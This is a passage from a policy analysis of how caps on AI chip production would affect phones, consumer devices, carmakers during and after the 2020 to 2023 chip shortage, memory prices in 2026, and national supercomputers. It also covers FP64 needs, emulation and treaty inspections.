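Governments could spare some phone research by banning only features that mainly help data centres. One candidate is TSMC's Super Power Rail, which delivers power through the back of the chip. Phones will skip the first process to use it, at 1.6 nm. TSMC plans to add it to the A14 family in 2029, a year after the basic version of A14. But AI chips could still benefit from the basic version.

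Another option would be to allow monitored research on new processes but prohibit AI chips that use them. Phones could then improve while accelerators stayed on older processes. A country that left the agreement would need time to design accelerators for the new process, since TSMC now starts working with customers at least two to three years before production. But AI companies would no longer help pay for new processes, even if they still bought many older chips, so phone and PC makers would face the costs in the last column of the table.

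If officials instead prohibited all research on shared processes, phone companies could not keep it going by paying for it themselves. *Slowing Moore's Law* predicted that manufacturers would still find some savings on existing production lines after research stopped, but prices would soon level off.

### Would consumers notice?

Some people who want to dismantle advanced chip factories argue that consumers would lose little except AI itself, even if the world gave up a decade of progress in AI hardware. They say phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years, a claim based on impressions rather than measurements. Their argument is much more plausible if governments freeze manufacturing technology than if they reverse it.

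Battery life shows the difference. TSMC expects its A14 process to use 25 to 30 percent less power than its 2 nm process at the same speed. Suppose every generation cuts the processor's power use by 27.5 percent, the processor uses a third of a phone's energy, and today's phone lasts 15 hours on one charge.

| Manufacturing process | Processor power at today's speed | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
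| One generation newer | 0.73 times today's | 16.5 hours |
| Today's | 1 | 15 hours |
| Four generations older, roughly a decade | 3.6 times today's | 8 hours |

Under a freeze, phone buyers would miss out on the extra hour and a half of battery life from the next generation, which many would not notice. If governments closed the newest plants, a new phone would last about half as long on a charge, unless its maker used a slower processor. Most people would notice either the shorter battery life or the slower processor.

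Consumers would see little difference in their electricity bills. A laptop processor that averages 10 watts for eight hours a day uses 29 kilowatt-hours a year, so a 27.5 percent saving is worth about $1.20 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same percentage saving on a 300-watt server processor that runs all year would be worth about $108. A company with 100,000 of these server processors would save almost $11 million a year. Without that saving, customers might eventually pay part of the difference through the price of online services.

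A freeze would affect costs more slowly. Cheap phones could keep catching up with today's expensive ones for several years, as chipmakers paid off their equipment. In the earlier example, once TSMC has recovered the cost of development and plants, making a wafer costs $4,000 instead of $14,000. Memory would be a harder problem, because without denser processes, makers could supply more of it only by processing more wafers, which would require more plants.

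People who buy cheap devices would probably lose the most in the end. *Slowing Moore's Law* concedes that regulating factories would probably put a floor under the price of computing, which would hurt low-power devices and poorer countries. Once cheap phones had caught up, a $100 phone would have much the same processor and memory every year.

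## Would cars and industrial machines face a shortage like that of 2020 to 2023?

A cap on AI chips would probably not cause a car shortage like that of 2020 to 2023. Carmakers then ran short of cheap chips made on mature processes, which AI accelerators do not use. An output cap might help carmakers, because AI demand has made memory for cars much more expensive in 2026. But they could be hurt by a cap on leading-edge or DRAM wafers, or by a definition of "AI chip" that included the processors in driver-assistance systems and robots.

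### How the car chip shortage developed

When the pandemic began in early 2020, carmakers' suppliers expected car sales to fall and cut their chip orders. Chipmakers gave the freed capacity to companies that made electronics for people working and studying at home. Car sales recovered in the second half of the year, but suppliers that reordered chips faced long waits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Shortage Constrains Vehicle Production* (2021).

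The shortage took several months to reduce car output. US output was back at its 2019 level from July to October 2020, then fell below it from November, according to the Chicago Fed's *Why the Automotive Chip Crisis Isn't Over (Yet)* (2022). Until then, factories were probably using chips they had ordered before the pandemic.

Several events in 2021 made the shortage worse. Early in the year, severe winter weather in Texas disrupted production at Samsung and at NXP, a large maker of car chips. A fire then damaged a Renesas plant in Japan. Renesas is another important supplier of car chips. Later in the year, Covid lockdowns disrupted work in Malaysia, where many companies package and test chips.

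Chipmakers also suspected that customers were ordering more than they needed. Suppose a chipmaker can supply 80 chips, two customers need 50 each, and the chipmaker divides its output in proportion to orders. If each orders 50, each gets 40. If one orders 100 instead, it gets 53 and the other gets 27. If both order 100, each gets 40 again, but the chipmaker has orders for 200 chips when its customers need only 100. The Congressional Research Service reports that fear of inflated orders made contract chipmakers reluctant to build new capacity unless customers made firm commitments.

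In September 2021, the US government asked companies for data on the shortage. More than 150 replied, including nearly every large chipmaker. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (January 2022) reported that buyers' median stock of the hardest-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. Median demand for the chips buyers highlighted was up to 17 percent higher than in 2019. Buyers chose which chips to report, so these figures describe the worst shortages rather than the average chip.

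The survey's process sizes are the most useful evidence for judging a cap, because the scarce chips were made on much larger processes than AI accelerators are. The microcontrollers, small processors that each run one function such as a brake or an airbag, used processes from 40 to 250 nm. The analog chips, which handle power and sensor signals, used 40 to 800 nm. AI accelerators use processes of 5 nm or newer.

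Recovery took longer than many economists expected. In July 2021, Krolikowski and Naggert (2021), in *Semiconductor Shortages and Vehicle Production and Prices*, guessed that the shortages and their effect on car prices would fade within six to nine months. But US vehicle output did not return to its 2019 level until August 2022, when chip delivery times were still up to four times as long as before the pandemic. Most forecasters at that point did not expect fairly normal supply until late 2024, but Politano (2023), in *Car Markets at the End of the Chip Shortage*, judged the shortage over by November 2023.

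### What it cost

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the consulting firm AlixPartners. Its *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion* (2021) forecast in September that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles and lose $210 billion in revenue that year because of the chip shortage, about twice the firm's forecast from May. The U.S. Department of Commerce later gave similar figures, nearly 8 million cars and more than $210 billion.

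Larger estimates of lost vehicle production include causes other than the chip shortage. The Chicago Fed reports that carmakers were on course to build over 35 million fewer vehicles from 2020 through 2022 than if output had stayed at its 2019 level. That figure includes losses from the factory closures of early 2020 and from shortages of other parts and workers. Politano estimates that the United States alone built about 4.75 million fewer vehicles between March 2020 and November 2023 than it would have without the pandemic.

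The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that higher dealer markups contributed substantially to the rise in new-car prices. Carmakers did not receive most of the increase. Between December 2019 and December 2022, consumers' prices for new vehicles rose 20.7 percent, while manufacturers' prices rose only 7.9 percent, according to Ford Authority (2023).

Manufacturers' price increases would have added about $2,400 to the price of a car that cost $30,000 in 2019 if dealers had kept the same percentage markup. The full increase was about $6,200, so larger dealer markups could explain more than 60 percent of it. Kelley Blue Book reports that the average markup at AutoNation, the largest US dealer group, rose from 5.1 to 14.6 percent of a car's price over roughly the same period. That change alone would raise the price of a car by 11 percent. Together with the manufacturers' increases, it implies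 a rise of about 20 percent, which is close to the full increase.

Dealers could charge so much because of strong demand as well as the chip shortage. Krolikowski and Naggert found that demand for cars was strong while dealers' stocks were falling sharply. With weaker demand, the same shortage would have raised prices less.

### Why cheap chips stopped expensive cars

AlixPartners' estimates of lost revenue and lost vehicles work out to about $27,000 per vehicle. If the missing chip cost $2, it held up a sale worth more than 13,000 times its price. A carmaker would have paid ten times the usual price for the chip, but chipmakers could not quickly make more because most plants were already running at over 90 percent of capacity.

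A car is also vulnerable because it needs so many different parts. If a car needs n kinds of chip and each is in stock with probability p, the chance that a factory can finish the car is:

chance of finishing the car = p^n

If each car needs 200 kinds of chip and a factory has a 99.9 percent chance of having each kind, it could finish 82 percent of its cars. If the chance for each kind fell to 99 percent, it could finish only 13 percent. The real fall would be smaller, because several chips often run short together and carmakers can leave out some features. Still, this is why a modest shortage of chips could cause a large shortage of cars.

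Small chip inventories made interruptions more damaging. If a chip plant closes for three weeks, a car factory with 40 days' supply can keep working, while one with five days' supply has to stop for 16 days. If that second factory normally makes 1,000 cars a day, it loses 16,000 cars.

Chipmakers had little reason to expand the mature processes that carmakers needed. By late 2021 they had committed $382 billion to new capacity, but only $23 billion (6 percent) was relevant to older car chips, according to an estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. Many of these chips come from plants that process 200 mm wafers, and new equipment for those plants was hard to buy. The Chicago Fed reports that mature capacity was growing by about 2 percent a year. At that rate, capacity would take eight years to grow 17 percent, as much as demand for some scarce chips had risen in two years.

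Carmakers had less bargaining power than their size suggests. TSMC made about 70 percent of the microcontrollers that cars needed, but the car industry provided only about 3 percent of TSMC's revenue. Smaller manufacturers were probably in an even weaker position. Microchip, an American chipmaker, gave priority to customers that committed to 12 months of non-cancellable orders, which a small maker of medical devices might not be able to afford.

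Carmakers used the chips they had for their most profitable models. The Federal Reserve (2022) noted that this worsened the shortage, because luxury cars contain more chips, and hybrid and electric cars need about twice as many as the average car.

### Which car chips could a cap reach?

Any cap designed for AI would exclude most car chips. The Chicago Fed cites an estimate that an average petrol car has more than 1,000 chips, 95 percent of them made on mature processes. In an advanced electric car, about half are.

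| Car part | Typical process | Likely effect of an output cap on AI chips | Input cap that would harm supply most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontrollers | 40 to 250 nm, newer ones 28 nm or below | None | A cap that also covered mature wafers |
| Analog and power chips | 40 to 800 nm | Slightly easier supply, if data centres buy fewer | A cap that also covered mature wafers |
| DRAM | DRAM makers' own processes | Lower prices | DRAM wafers |
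| Powerful driver-assistance and cockpit processors | 8 nm or newer | Easier supply, unless they count as AI chips | Leading-edge wafers |

A plant that stopped making accelerators could not easily make microcontrollers instead. Its equipment is much more expensive than what is needed to make a 180 nm chip. The chip would also have to be redesigned, and carmakers would have to test the new version because car chips must survive temperatures from −40°C to 150°C. An output cap would therefore do little to relieve a future shortage of mature chips.

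The trade rules in MIRI's draft treaty would mostly spare mature chips too, because every scarce process the Commerce Department listed was older than the draft's 28 nm threshold. But carmakers are adopting 28 nm microcontrollers, and exporting these to countries outside the treaty would need authorisation.

A cap on leading-edge wafers could cause a shortage closer to that of 2021. A carmaker may be unable to sell a car without a processor for its central screen, because the screen also shows the picture from the rear-view camera that US law requires. But this shortage would affect expensive and electric cars first, while the 2021 shortage also stopped production of simple ones.

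### The Nexperia dispute

Carmakers can run out of simple chips for reasons unrelated to AI demand. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other basic components that often cost a few cents or less. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at the company because it feared Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe. China responded in early October by banning exports of Nexperia products from its territory. About 70 percent of the company's products went through a packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China.

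Honda soon stopped production at a car plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. Other carmakers searched for substitutes, which they had to test before using. In November China began to allow exports for civilian use, and the Dutch government suspended its order. But Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese parts remained in conflict. S&P Global's *Navigating the upcoming automotive DRAM chip shortage* (2025) described the car industry late that month as "just exiting the Nexperia crisis".

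A cap on AI chips could neither have caused nor prevented this shortage, which began with a dispute over who controlled a company. But the dispute points to an indirect danger of any international cap. If one government accused another of cheating and restricted trade, the other might retaliate by withholding simple chips. Carmakers could then face a shortage even though the agreement covered none of the parts they use.

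### Memory for cars in 2026

DRAM is the clearest link between AI and the price of cars. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that car-grade DDR4 and LPDDR4, older types of DRAM common in car screens and driver-assistance systems, cost about 70 percent more than a year earlier. Carmakers have little influence over the three companies that dominate DRAM production, because cars account for a low single-digit percentage of DRAM revenue, according to CBT News.

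Carmakers could still get memory if they paid enough. In May, S&P Global (2026) described the problem as "not a volume crisis yet". In February, S&P Global (2026) had advised dealers to tell customers to expect higher costs and missing features in 2026, but not a general shortage of cars like the one in 2021.

By November, Bosch, the German car-parts maker, had put the extra cost of memory across its whole group at about €2 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits* (2026). Bosch also estimated how much dearer memory, circuit boards and ceramic capacitors together would add to the cost of a car in China in 2027:

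| Type of car | Extra cost in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Petrol car with basic driver assistance | CNY 2,000 to 3,000 ($300 to $450) |
| Electric car with some advanced features | CNY 4,000 to 8,000 ($600 to $1,200) |
| Car with a high-end cockpit processor and advanced driver assistance | CNY 10,000 to 20,000 ($1,500 to $3,000) |
| Car with the highest specification of both | CNY 20,000 to 25,000 ($3,000 to $3,750) |

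Chinese carmakers cannot easily pass these costs on. The average price of a new electric or hybrid car in China fell from CNY 184,000 in 2023 to CNY 154,000 in October 2026, and vehicle makers' profit margin was only 1.5 percent in the first half of 2026. At that margin, the profit on an average-priced car is about CNY 2,300, less than the extra cost Bosch expects for a moderately equipped electric car. In 2021, by contrast, strong demand let dealers raise prices.

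Some companies have nonetheless started charging more. In July, the Chinese carmaker BYD raised the price of its driver-assistance package by 20 percent (Morales, *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars*, 2026). General Motors expects about $2 billion of extra costs in 2026, but that figure includes raw materials and transport as well as chips (KSL, *GM shares sink as automaker signals rising cost pressures*).

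Supply may be tighter in 2027. According to TrendForce data cited by Yicai Global, customers other than cloud and AI companies will get only 60 to 70 percent of the memory they requested. The true shortfall could be smaller, because buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need. Chipmakers suspected buyers of doing this in 2021.

A cap on AI chip production should lower memory costs for carmakers, though not to their old level. Suppose the memory in an electric car cost CNY 1,500 before the shortage and now costs CNY 4,500. If halving HBM production lowered DRAM prices by 21 percent, as in the earlier example for phones, the carmaker would save about CNY 950, just under a third of the increase. Cars use so little of the world's DRAM that a small part of the freed capacity could meet their needs, but carmakers would have to compete with cloud companies for it.

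The benefit would be smaller for older designs. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S (2025) expect memory makers to stop producing DDR4 and LPDDR4 for cars around the end of 2027. S&P Global warns that these types will then be unavailable at any price, and that most cars planned for production in 2028 will need redesigned electronics. Carmakers cannot fit newer memory unless the processor supports it. Lines that stopped making HBM would probably switch to DDR5 or LPDDR5, not to the older types. Under a cap, memory makers might keep older lines open for longer, but only if carmakers paid enough to make that worthwhile.

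A cap on all DRAM wafers would hurt carmakers and other civilian buyers. If carmakers could not get enough memory, they would probably build fewer cheap cars, as they did in 2021. S&P Global expects the same response if the present shortage worsens, even though entry-level cars use relatively little memory.

### Processors that might count as AI chips

Driver-assistance systems and robots run AI models on processors that resemble small accelerators. Nvidia's Thor, for example, uses the same Blackwell design family as the company's data-centre chips, and TSMC makes both on closely related processes. Carmakers use Thor for automated driving, and Nvidia sells it for robots as the Jetson Thor.

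Measured by the TPP score, a Thor has about a quarter of an H100's capacity. Nvidia rates the most powerful Jetson version at 1,035 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives:

TPP = 1,035 × 4 = 4,140

The H100 scores 15,824, so one Thor is about 0.26 H100-equivalents. Sixty-two Thors would exceed the 16 H100-equivalents above which MIRI's draft requires monitoring. If officials counted robots in the same building as one cluster, a warehouse with 62 Thor-powered robots might need inspections.

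A production cap that included these processors could raise their price sharply. If AI companies would pay $10,000 for the right to make one more H100-equivalent, the share of that right needed to make one Thor would be worth about $2,600. That is nearly as much as the $2,999 that Nvidia charged bulk buyers for the module when it launched in 2025. Carmakers could use weaker processors, but S&P Global notes that regulators require many driver-assistance features, especially in Europe. Basic features such as automatic braking need far less computing power, so a sensible threshold would probably exempt their processors from the cap.

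Governments could instead define AI chips by their use of HBM. Thor would then be exempt, because it uses LPDDR5X, a type of memory also used in phones. But some processors can work in both cars and data centres. Elon Musk told investors in October 2025 that Tesla could use surplus AI5 chips, designed for cars and robots, in its data centres. An exemption for car processors would therefore need some check on where the chips went.

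Carmakers would benefit if an output cap exempted driver-assistance processors, because TSMC could use some of the freed wafers to make more of them. S&P Global expects chip revenue from the more capable driver-assistance systems to double between 2026 and 2031, so demand for those wafers would probably be strong. The cap could still slow the development of these systems, because companies train the underlying models on accelerators in data centres.

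### Packaging, power chips and other shared parts

A cap on CoWoS packaging would have little effect on most car chips, which use much simpler packages with metal leads. AI servers and cars overlap more in their ordinary materials and components. The servers contain large circuit boards and thousands of ceramic capacitors, and cars need both. Bosch includes these parts in its forecast, which suggests that they are becoming a serious cost for carmakers, but its published ranges combine them with memory.

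AI also affects some mature chips. In May S&P Global reported that AI demand was putting pressure on power devices and packaging as well as on advanced processes. Power devices convert electricity from one voltage to another, and both electric cars and data centres need them. An output cap should ease this pressure by reducing the number of new AI servers. The effect on car prices would probably be small, since there is no sign in 2026 that a shortage of power devices has stopped car production on the scale of 2021.

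### Factory controllers, medical scanners and telecom equipment

In June 2026 nine American trade associations, representing carmakers, medical-device makers, telecom companies and retailers, wrote to the US government about the memory shortage. NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026) warned of "risks to the production and availability" of cars and medical devices and of higher costs for internet networks. The associations wanted government help, so they had reason to stress the danger, and they gave no figures for lost production.

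A cap would barely affect a typical factory controller, which reads sensors and switches motors on and off. It uses microcontrollers and analog chips made on mature processes, and needs little memory. Factory robots and cameras that inspect products are more exposed, because some use processors such as the Jetson Thor. A factory owner who could not get these processors might have to postpone a new production line, but existing machines would keep working.

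Medical equipment varies more in the chips it uses. An infusion pump needs a few cheap, mature chips, and the Commerce Department listed medical devices among the products that the 2021 shortage affected. CT and MRI scanners also use powerful computers, often with graphics processors, to turn measurements into images. If a $1 million scanner contained $10,000 worth of these processors, doubling their price would raise the scanner's cost by only 1 percent. A ban on selling that model of processor would do more harm, because the scanner's manufacturer might need new regulatory approval to use a replacement. In its letter, the coalition asks for faster approval when memory shortages force similar changes.

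Telecom equipment contains the most parts that a cap could affect. Mobile base stations use advanced processors and programmable chips, and some large internet routers use HBM to hold data while it waits for a free connection. An output cap would probably not affect these products if it exempted networking chips. A cap on HBM would affect the routers that use it, unless governments reserved some for router makers. Home routers and television boxes need only ordinary DRAM, so a cap would affect the cost of their memory much as it would for PCs.

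## What would happen to national supercomputers and large-scale scientific computing?

A cap on AI chips would not have to harm large-scale science. The accelerators in the ten fastest public supercomputers equal about 0.5 percent of the AI computing power made in 2026, so governments could easily reserve enough chips to replace them. But most of the reserved chips would be designed for AI, and some recent AI chips are poor at the high-precision arithmetic that many simulations need. Laboratories would probably also have to accept inspections, because supercomputers used for climate simulations can also train AI models.

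### What the largest machines run on

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that involves solving a large system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64). The fastest machines exceed one exaflop, or a billion billion operations per second.

In June 2026, 277 of the 500 systems on the TOP500 list used accelerators, up from 255 six months earlier, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The largest machines depend on accelerators most. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* reports that machines without accelerators made up 24.4 percent of the systems added to the list in November 2025, but only 9.4 percent of the added capacity.

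The table shows the ten fastest public machines in November 2026. It leaves out three machines that are faster than some of these but belong to Microsoft and the Italian energy company Eni. The top ten had not changed since June, according to TOP500 (2026).

| Machine | FP64 speed (exaflops) | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2.20 | None | – |
| El Capitan, United States | 1.81 | 45,000 AMD MI300A | 45,000 |
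| Frontier, United States | 1.35 | 38,400 AMD MI250X | 15,000 |
| Aurora, United States | 1.01 | 63,700 Intel GPU Max | 54,000 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 1.00 | 23,500 Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 |
| Fugaku, Japan | 0.44 | None | – |
| Alps, Switzerland | 0.43 | 10,400 Nvidia GH200 | 10,000 |
| LUMI, Finland | 0.38 | 11,700 AMD MI250X | 4,500 |
| Hangang, South Korea | 0.34 | About 8,000 Nvidia GH200 | 8,000 |
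| Leonardo, Italy | 0.24 | 13,800 Nvidia A100 | 4,500 |
| Total | 9.2 | About 215,000 | About 165,000 |

The accelerator counts are estimates. TOP500 publishes the number of "cores" in each machine, which includes the computing blocks inside accelerators. An MI300A has 252 cores (24 ordinary processor cores and 228 graphics blocks), so El Capitan's 11.34 million cores correspond to 45,000 chips. The count for Hangang comes from comparing its speed with that of Alps, which uses the same chip. The last column compares the chips' 16-bit speeds with the H100's.

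El Capitan belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which helps maintain American nuclear weapons. The United States stopped test explosions in 1992, so its weapons laboratories use simulations to judge how ageing warheads would behave. Civilian scientists use Frontier and Aurora to study subjects such as fusion plasmas, new materials and exploding stars. JUPITER runs detailed climate models, and the Swiss weather service uses Alps for its forecasts.

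LineShine shows that a leading supercomputer does not need accelerators. Export controls prevented its builders from buying American graphics processors, so they used only general-purpose processors (翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*). The machine has run 22 applications across more than ten million cores at once.

### How small a quota would science need?

AI companies use far more accelerators than these laboratories do. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. That was 65.5 percent of the main manufacturers' output, so their combined output was about 4.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly output has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, output in 2026 would be about 33 million H100-equivalents.

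The public machines' 165,000 H100-equivalents are 0.5 percent of that. The comparison is approximate, because Epoch AI converts chips by their 8-bit speed, and doing the same here would lower the totals for Frontier and LUMI. Broadcom delivered about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, it takes about eight days to ship as much computing power as the ten machines contain.

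Scientific computing used to account for a larger share of demand for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 148,000 A100s in the first quarter of 2022, though it calls the figure incomplete. The Leonardo supercomputer's 13,800 A100s would have been more than 9 percent of that total.

A quota would have to cover only each year's new machines. If laboratories replaced all 215,000 accelerators over five years, they would need 43,000 a year. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the average for the TPUs that Broadcom shipped, that comes to about 108,000 H100-equivalents a year.

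The rest of the TOP500 would need more accelerators. The ten machines provide 9.2 of the list's 19.57 exaflops. If the other systems use as many accelerators per exaflop as the eight accelerated machines in the table, the whole list has about 550,000. This estimate is probably too high, because some of those systems have no accelerators. The estimate also includes company machines that do little science. For that reason, *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* (Morgan, 2026) excludes many cloud and telecom systems.

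Whether these needs look small depends on how strict the cap is. The table compares them with 2026 output and with two caps from the earlier discussion of MIRI's draft treaty. The first cap would allow enough production to replace the world's chips evenly over four years, and the second only enough to replace chips that have already worn out.

| Annual need | Share of 2026 output | Share under even replacement | Share if only worn-out chips are replaced |
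|---|---|---|---|
| Ten public machines | 0.3% | 0.9% | 8% |
| Whole TOP500 list | 0.8% | 2.3% | 21% |

Scientific computing would therefore most need a reserved share of chips under the strictest cap, which is also when AI companies would have the strongest reason to object to reserving one.

New government machines could make the quota much larger. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced plans for Solstice, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Those chips would equal about 230,000 H100s, more than all ten machines in the table. Solstice is meant for AI as well as science, so officials would have to decide whether all of it belonged in a scientific quota.

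### Reserved chips could still be too expensive

A laboratory with a guaranteed right to buy chips under a quota would still have to pay for them. If an output cap made accelerators scarce, manufacturers would want to charge laboratories what AI companies would pay. If accelerators made up half the cost of a $500 million supercomputer and their price doubled, the same machine would cost $750 million. A laboratory with a fixed $500 million budget could afford one only two-thirds as large.

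Laboratories already buy few new machines. Only 27 systems joined the TOP500 in November 2026, the fewest since the list began in 1993. According to 翁, the list's organisers think much of the new hardware is going to AI data centres instead. Shilov (2026) gives a similar explanation in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. AI companies are not necessarily outbidding laboratories, though. Morgan argues that supercomputers no longer double in speed every two years mainly because governments spend too little on them.

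Old supercomputers can remain useful for a long time. Fugaku entered service in 2020 and still ranks third on the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) benchmark, which resembles many scientific programs more closely than HPL does. A gap of two or three years in chip supplies would delay new research, but most existing work could continue. A longer gap would raise repair and electricity costs. Breakdowns would be especially serious for weather services, because they cannot postpone a forecast until a machine is repaired.

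### Why scientists need FP64

A 64-bit floating-point number (FP64) keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, while a 16-bit one (FP16) keeps about three. Most AI models tolerate small rounding errors, but a simulation may repeat a calculation millions of times, so the errors can build up.

Suppose a weather model stores an air pressure of 1,000 units and adds 0.1 at each step. Near 1,000, FP16 can represent only multiples of 0.5, so the computer rounds every result back to 1,000. After 100 steps the pressure is still 1,000 instead of 1,010. In FP64, the gap between neighbouring numbers is about a ten-trillionth of a unit.

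Some scientific programs can run at lower precision. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run most of its main forecasting model in 32-bit arithmetic since 2021, and used the time it saved to make the forecasts more detailed. But researchers have to test each program before they lower its precision, and some calculations fail without FP64.

Chip designers have put much more effort into the low-precision arithmetic that AI companies want. The table gives approximate peak speeds from the manufacturers' specifications, in trillions of operations per second.

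| Accelerator | Year | FP64 | FP16 | FP16 speed divided by FP64 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| AMD MI300A | 2023 | 123 | 981 | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 37 | 2,250 | 61 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 79 | 2,500 | 32 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 1.3 | 2,250 | 1,700 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 33 | 4,000 | 120 |

Nvidia cut FP64 performance most sharply in the B300, which has less than a fiftieth of the H100's. A quota measured in H100-equivalents would count one B300 as more than two H100s, even though it is far worse than a single H100 for work that needs native FP64. Laboratories would therefore need the right to choose particular chip models as well as a share of total computing power.

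AMD has also reduced FP64 speed since the MI300A, but by less. Roach (2026) reports in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that Lux, a new American machine with MI355X accelerators, entered the November list in 14th place. Lux is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the Department of Energy. The second, Discovery, is due to use the MI430X, which AMD designed with stronger FP64 hardware for scientific customers.

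### Can low-precision chips imitate FP64?

Software can split a precise multiplication into many less precise ones, much as people do on paper. To multiply 47 by 36, someone can work out 40 × 30, 40 × 6, 7 × 30 and 7 × 6, then add the results. The Ozaki scheme applies the same idea to large tables of numbers, or matrices.

The significant digits of an FP64 number take up 53 bits. A program can cut them into eight slices of about seven bits each and multiply the slices on the chip's 8-bit units. There are 64 pairs of slices, but the program can skip those too small to affect the answer, which leaves about 36. The approximate speed is:

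emulated FP64 speed ≈ 8-bit speed / number of slice products

An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so this version could reach at most 55 trillion FP64 operations per second, slightly fewer than the chip's own FP64 units can do. A B200 could reach 125 trillion, more than three times its native FP64 speed.

Newer versions of FP64 emulation need fewer multiplications. Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura reported in 2025 that theirs reached 57 to 80 trillion operations per second on Nvidia's GH200, faster than native FP64 in their tests. On an RTX 4090 gaming card it reached 7.4 to 9.8 trillion, compared with a native peak of about 1.3 trillion. In an earlier test, Ootomo, Ozaki and Yokota used emulation to simulate quantum circuits up to 4.3 times faster while keeping FP64 accuracy.

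If a matrix contains both very large and very small numbers, the program may need more slices to keep the small ones accurate, which slows it down. Emulation depends on which low-precision units the chip has. Nvidia greatly reduced the B300's capacity for 8-bit integer arithmetic, so programmers have to adapt the method to that chip's floating-point units.

The larger problem is that many simulations spend little time multiplying large matrices. Weather models, for example, repeatedly update each point from its neighbours, and fetching the data can take longer than the arithmetic. On the HPCG benchmark, which measures this kind of work, El Capitan reaches only 1 percent of its HPL speed and Fugaku 3.6 percent.

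A chip with slow FP64 can sometimes keep up on such work. A B300 can read about 8 trillion bytes of memory per second and natively do about 1.3 trillion FP64 operations per second. That is just about enough for a program that does two operations for every 12 bytes it reads. A program that does one operation per byte would need 8 trillion operations per second, so it would run at about a sixth of the speed that the memory allows.

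Given these results, a quota of AI chips for science would be more useful than the chips' FP64 specifications suggest, but laboratories would still have to rewrite and test old programs. They would also need plenty of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a cap on HBM could hurt them even if it exempted their processors.

### Could science have its own chips?

China and Japan have each made processors for a single national supercomputer. LineShine's 13.8 million cores work out to about 45,000 LX2 processors, which the computing centre in Shenzhen designed with Huawei, according to Morgan. Each LX2 has a peak FP64 speed of about 60 trillion operations per second, nearly the same as each MI300A in El Capitan, based on TOP500's figures. Japan's Fugaku has about 159,000 A64FX processors, which Fujitsu designed with the research institute RIKEN.

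LineShine is also less specialised in AI arithmetic. A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets a machine do most of its calculations in low precision and then correct the answer to FP64 accuracy. LineShine runs 3.6 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on ordinary HPL, compared with 9.6 times for El Capitan and 24.4 times for SoftBank's CHIE-4, which uses Nvidia B200s.

LineShine pays a modest price in electricity. It does about 52 billion FP64 operations per second for each watt, compared with 61 billion for El Capitan. Its financial cost is unknown, but a rough example shows why sharing a design matters. Suppose a scientific chip costs $500 million to design and $5,000 to make:

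| Chips made | Design cost per chip | Total cost per chip | Cost of 45,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | $11,100 | $16,100 | $725 million |
| 200,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 | $338 million |

A laboratory that paid for its own processor design would spend more on processors alone than the $600 million contract price of El Capitan. A design shared by several countries could be affordable. The eight accelerated public machines contain about 215,000 accelerators, so replacing them over five years would create enough demand for a shared design if the laboratories agreed on one and rewrote their programs for it.

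AI companies pay much of the cost of developing the chips that laboratories buy. A strict cap would reduce sales of AI chips and leave chip designers with less money to spend on scientific versions such as the MI430X. Governments might have to replace some of that money even if they exempted every scientific chip from the cap.

An exemption would also need the right measure. Because TPP counts bit length, it gives FP64 operations four times as much weight as FP16 ones. A chip that could do 250 trillion FP64 operations per second, and was no faster at lower precision, would score 16,000, slightly more than an H100, but could do only about a quarter as many operations per second for AI training. By TPP, LineShine counts as about 11,000 H100-equivalents, although it has no accelerators.

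### How would inspectors treat a supercomputer?

MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of supercomputers even if governments exempted their chips from the production cap. Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" as an example of clusters that must be in declared facilities. Much smaller university clusters could also exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

Article VII requires continuous checks of how the chips are used. Inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure electricity use, heat and network traffic. Operators might have to declare their programs, and inspectors could rerun some of them to see whether the results matched. If the treaty's technical body could not confirm that a machine was obeying the rules, its owner would have to switch it off.

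Many scientific centres could easily provide much of this information, because they already take applications for computing time and keep records of each job. Repairs would add some paperwork, because the draft requires 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, except in emergencies, and treats broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction. If 2 percent of El Capitan's accelerators failed each year, the laboratory would need to replace about 35 every two weeks. Keeping spares on site would prevent most delays.

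The draft would also let officials restrict how chips operate, including the speed of the connections between them. Limiting connection speed could slow AI training with less effect on the use of finished models, which needs less communication between chips. But it would be a poor rule for supercomputers, since large simulations also need fast connections.

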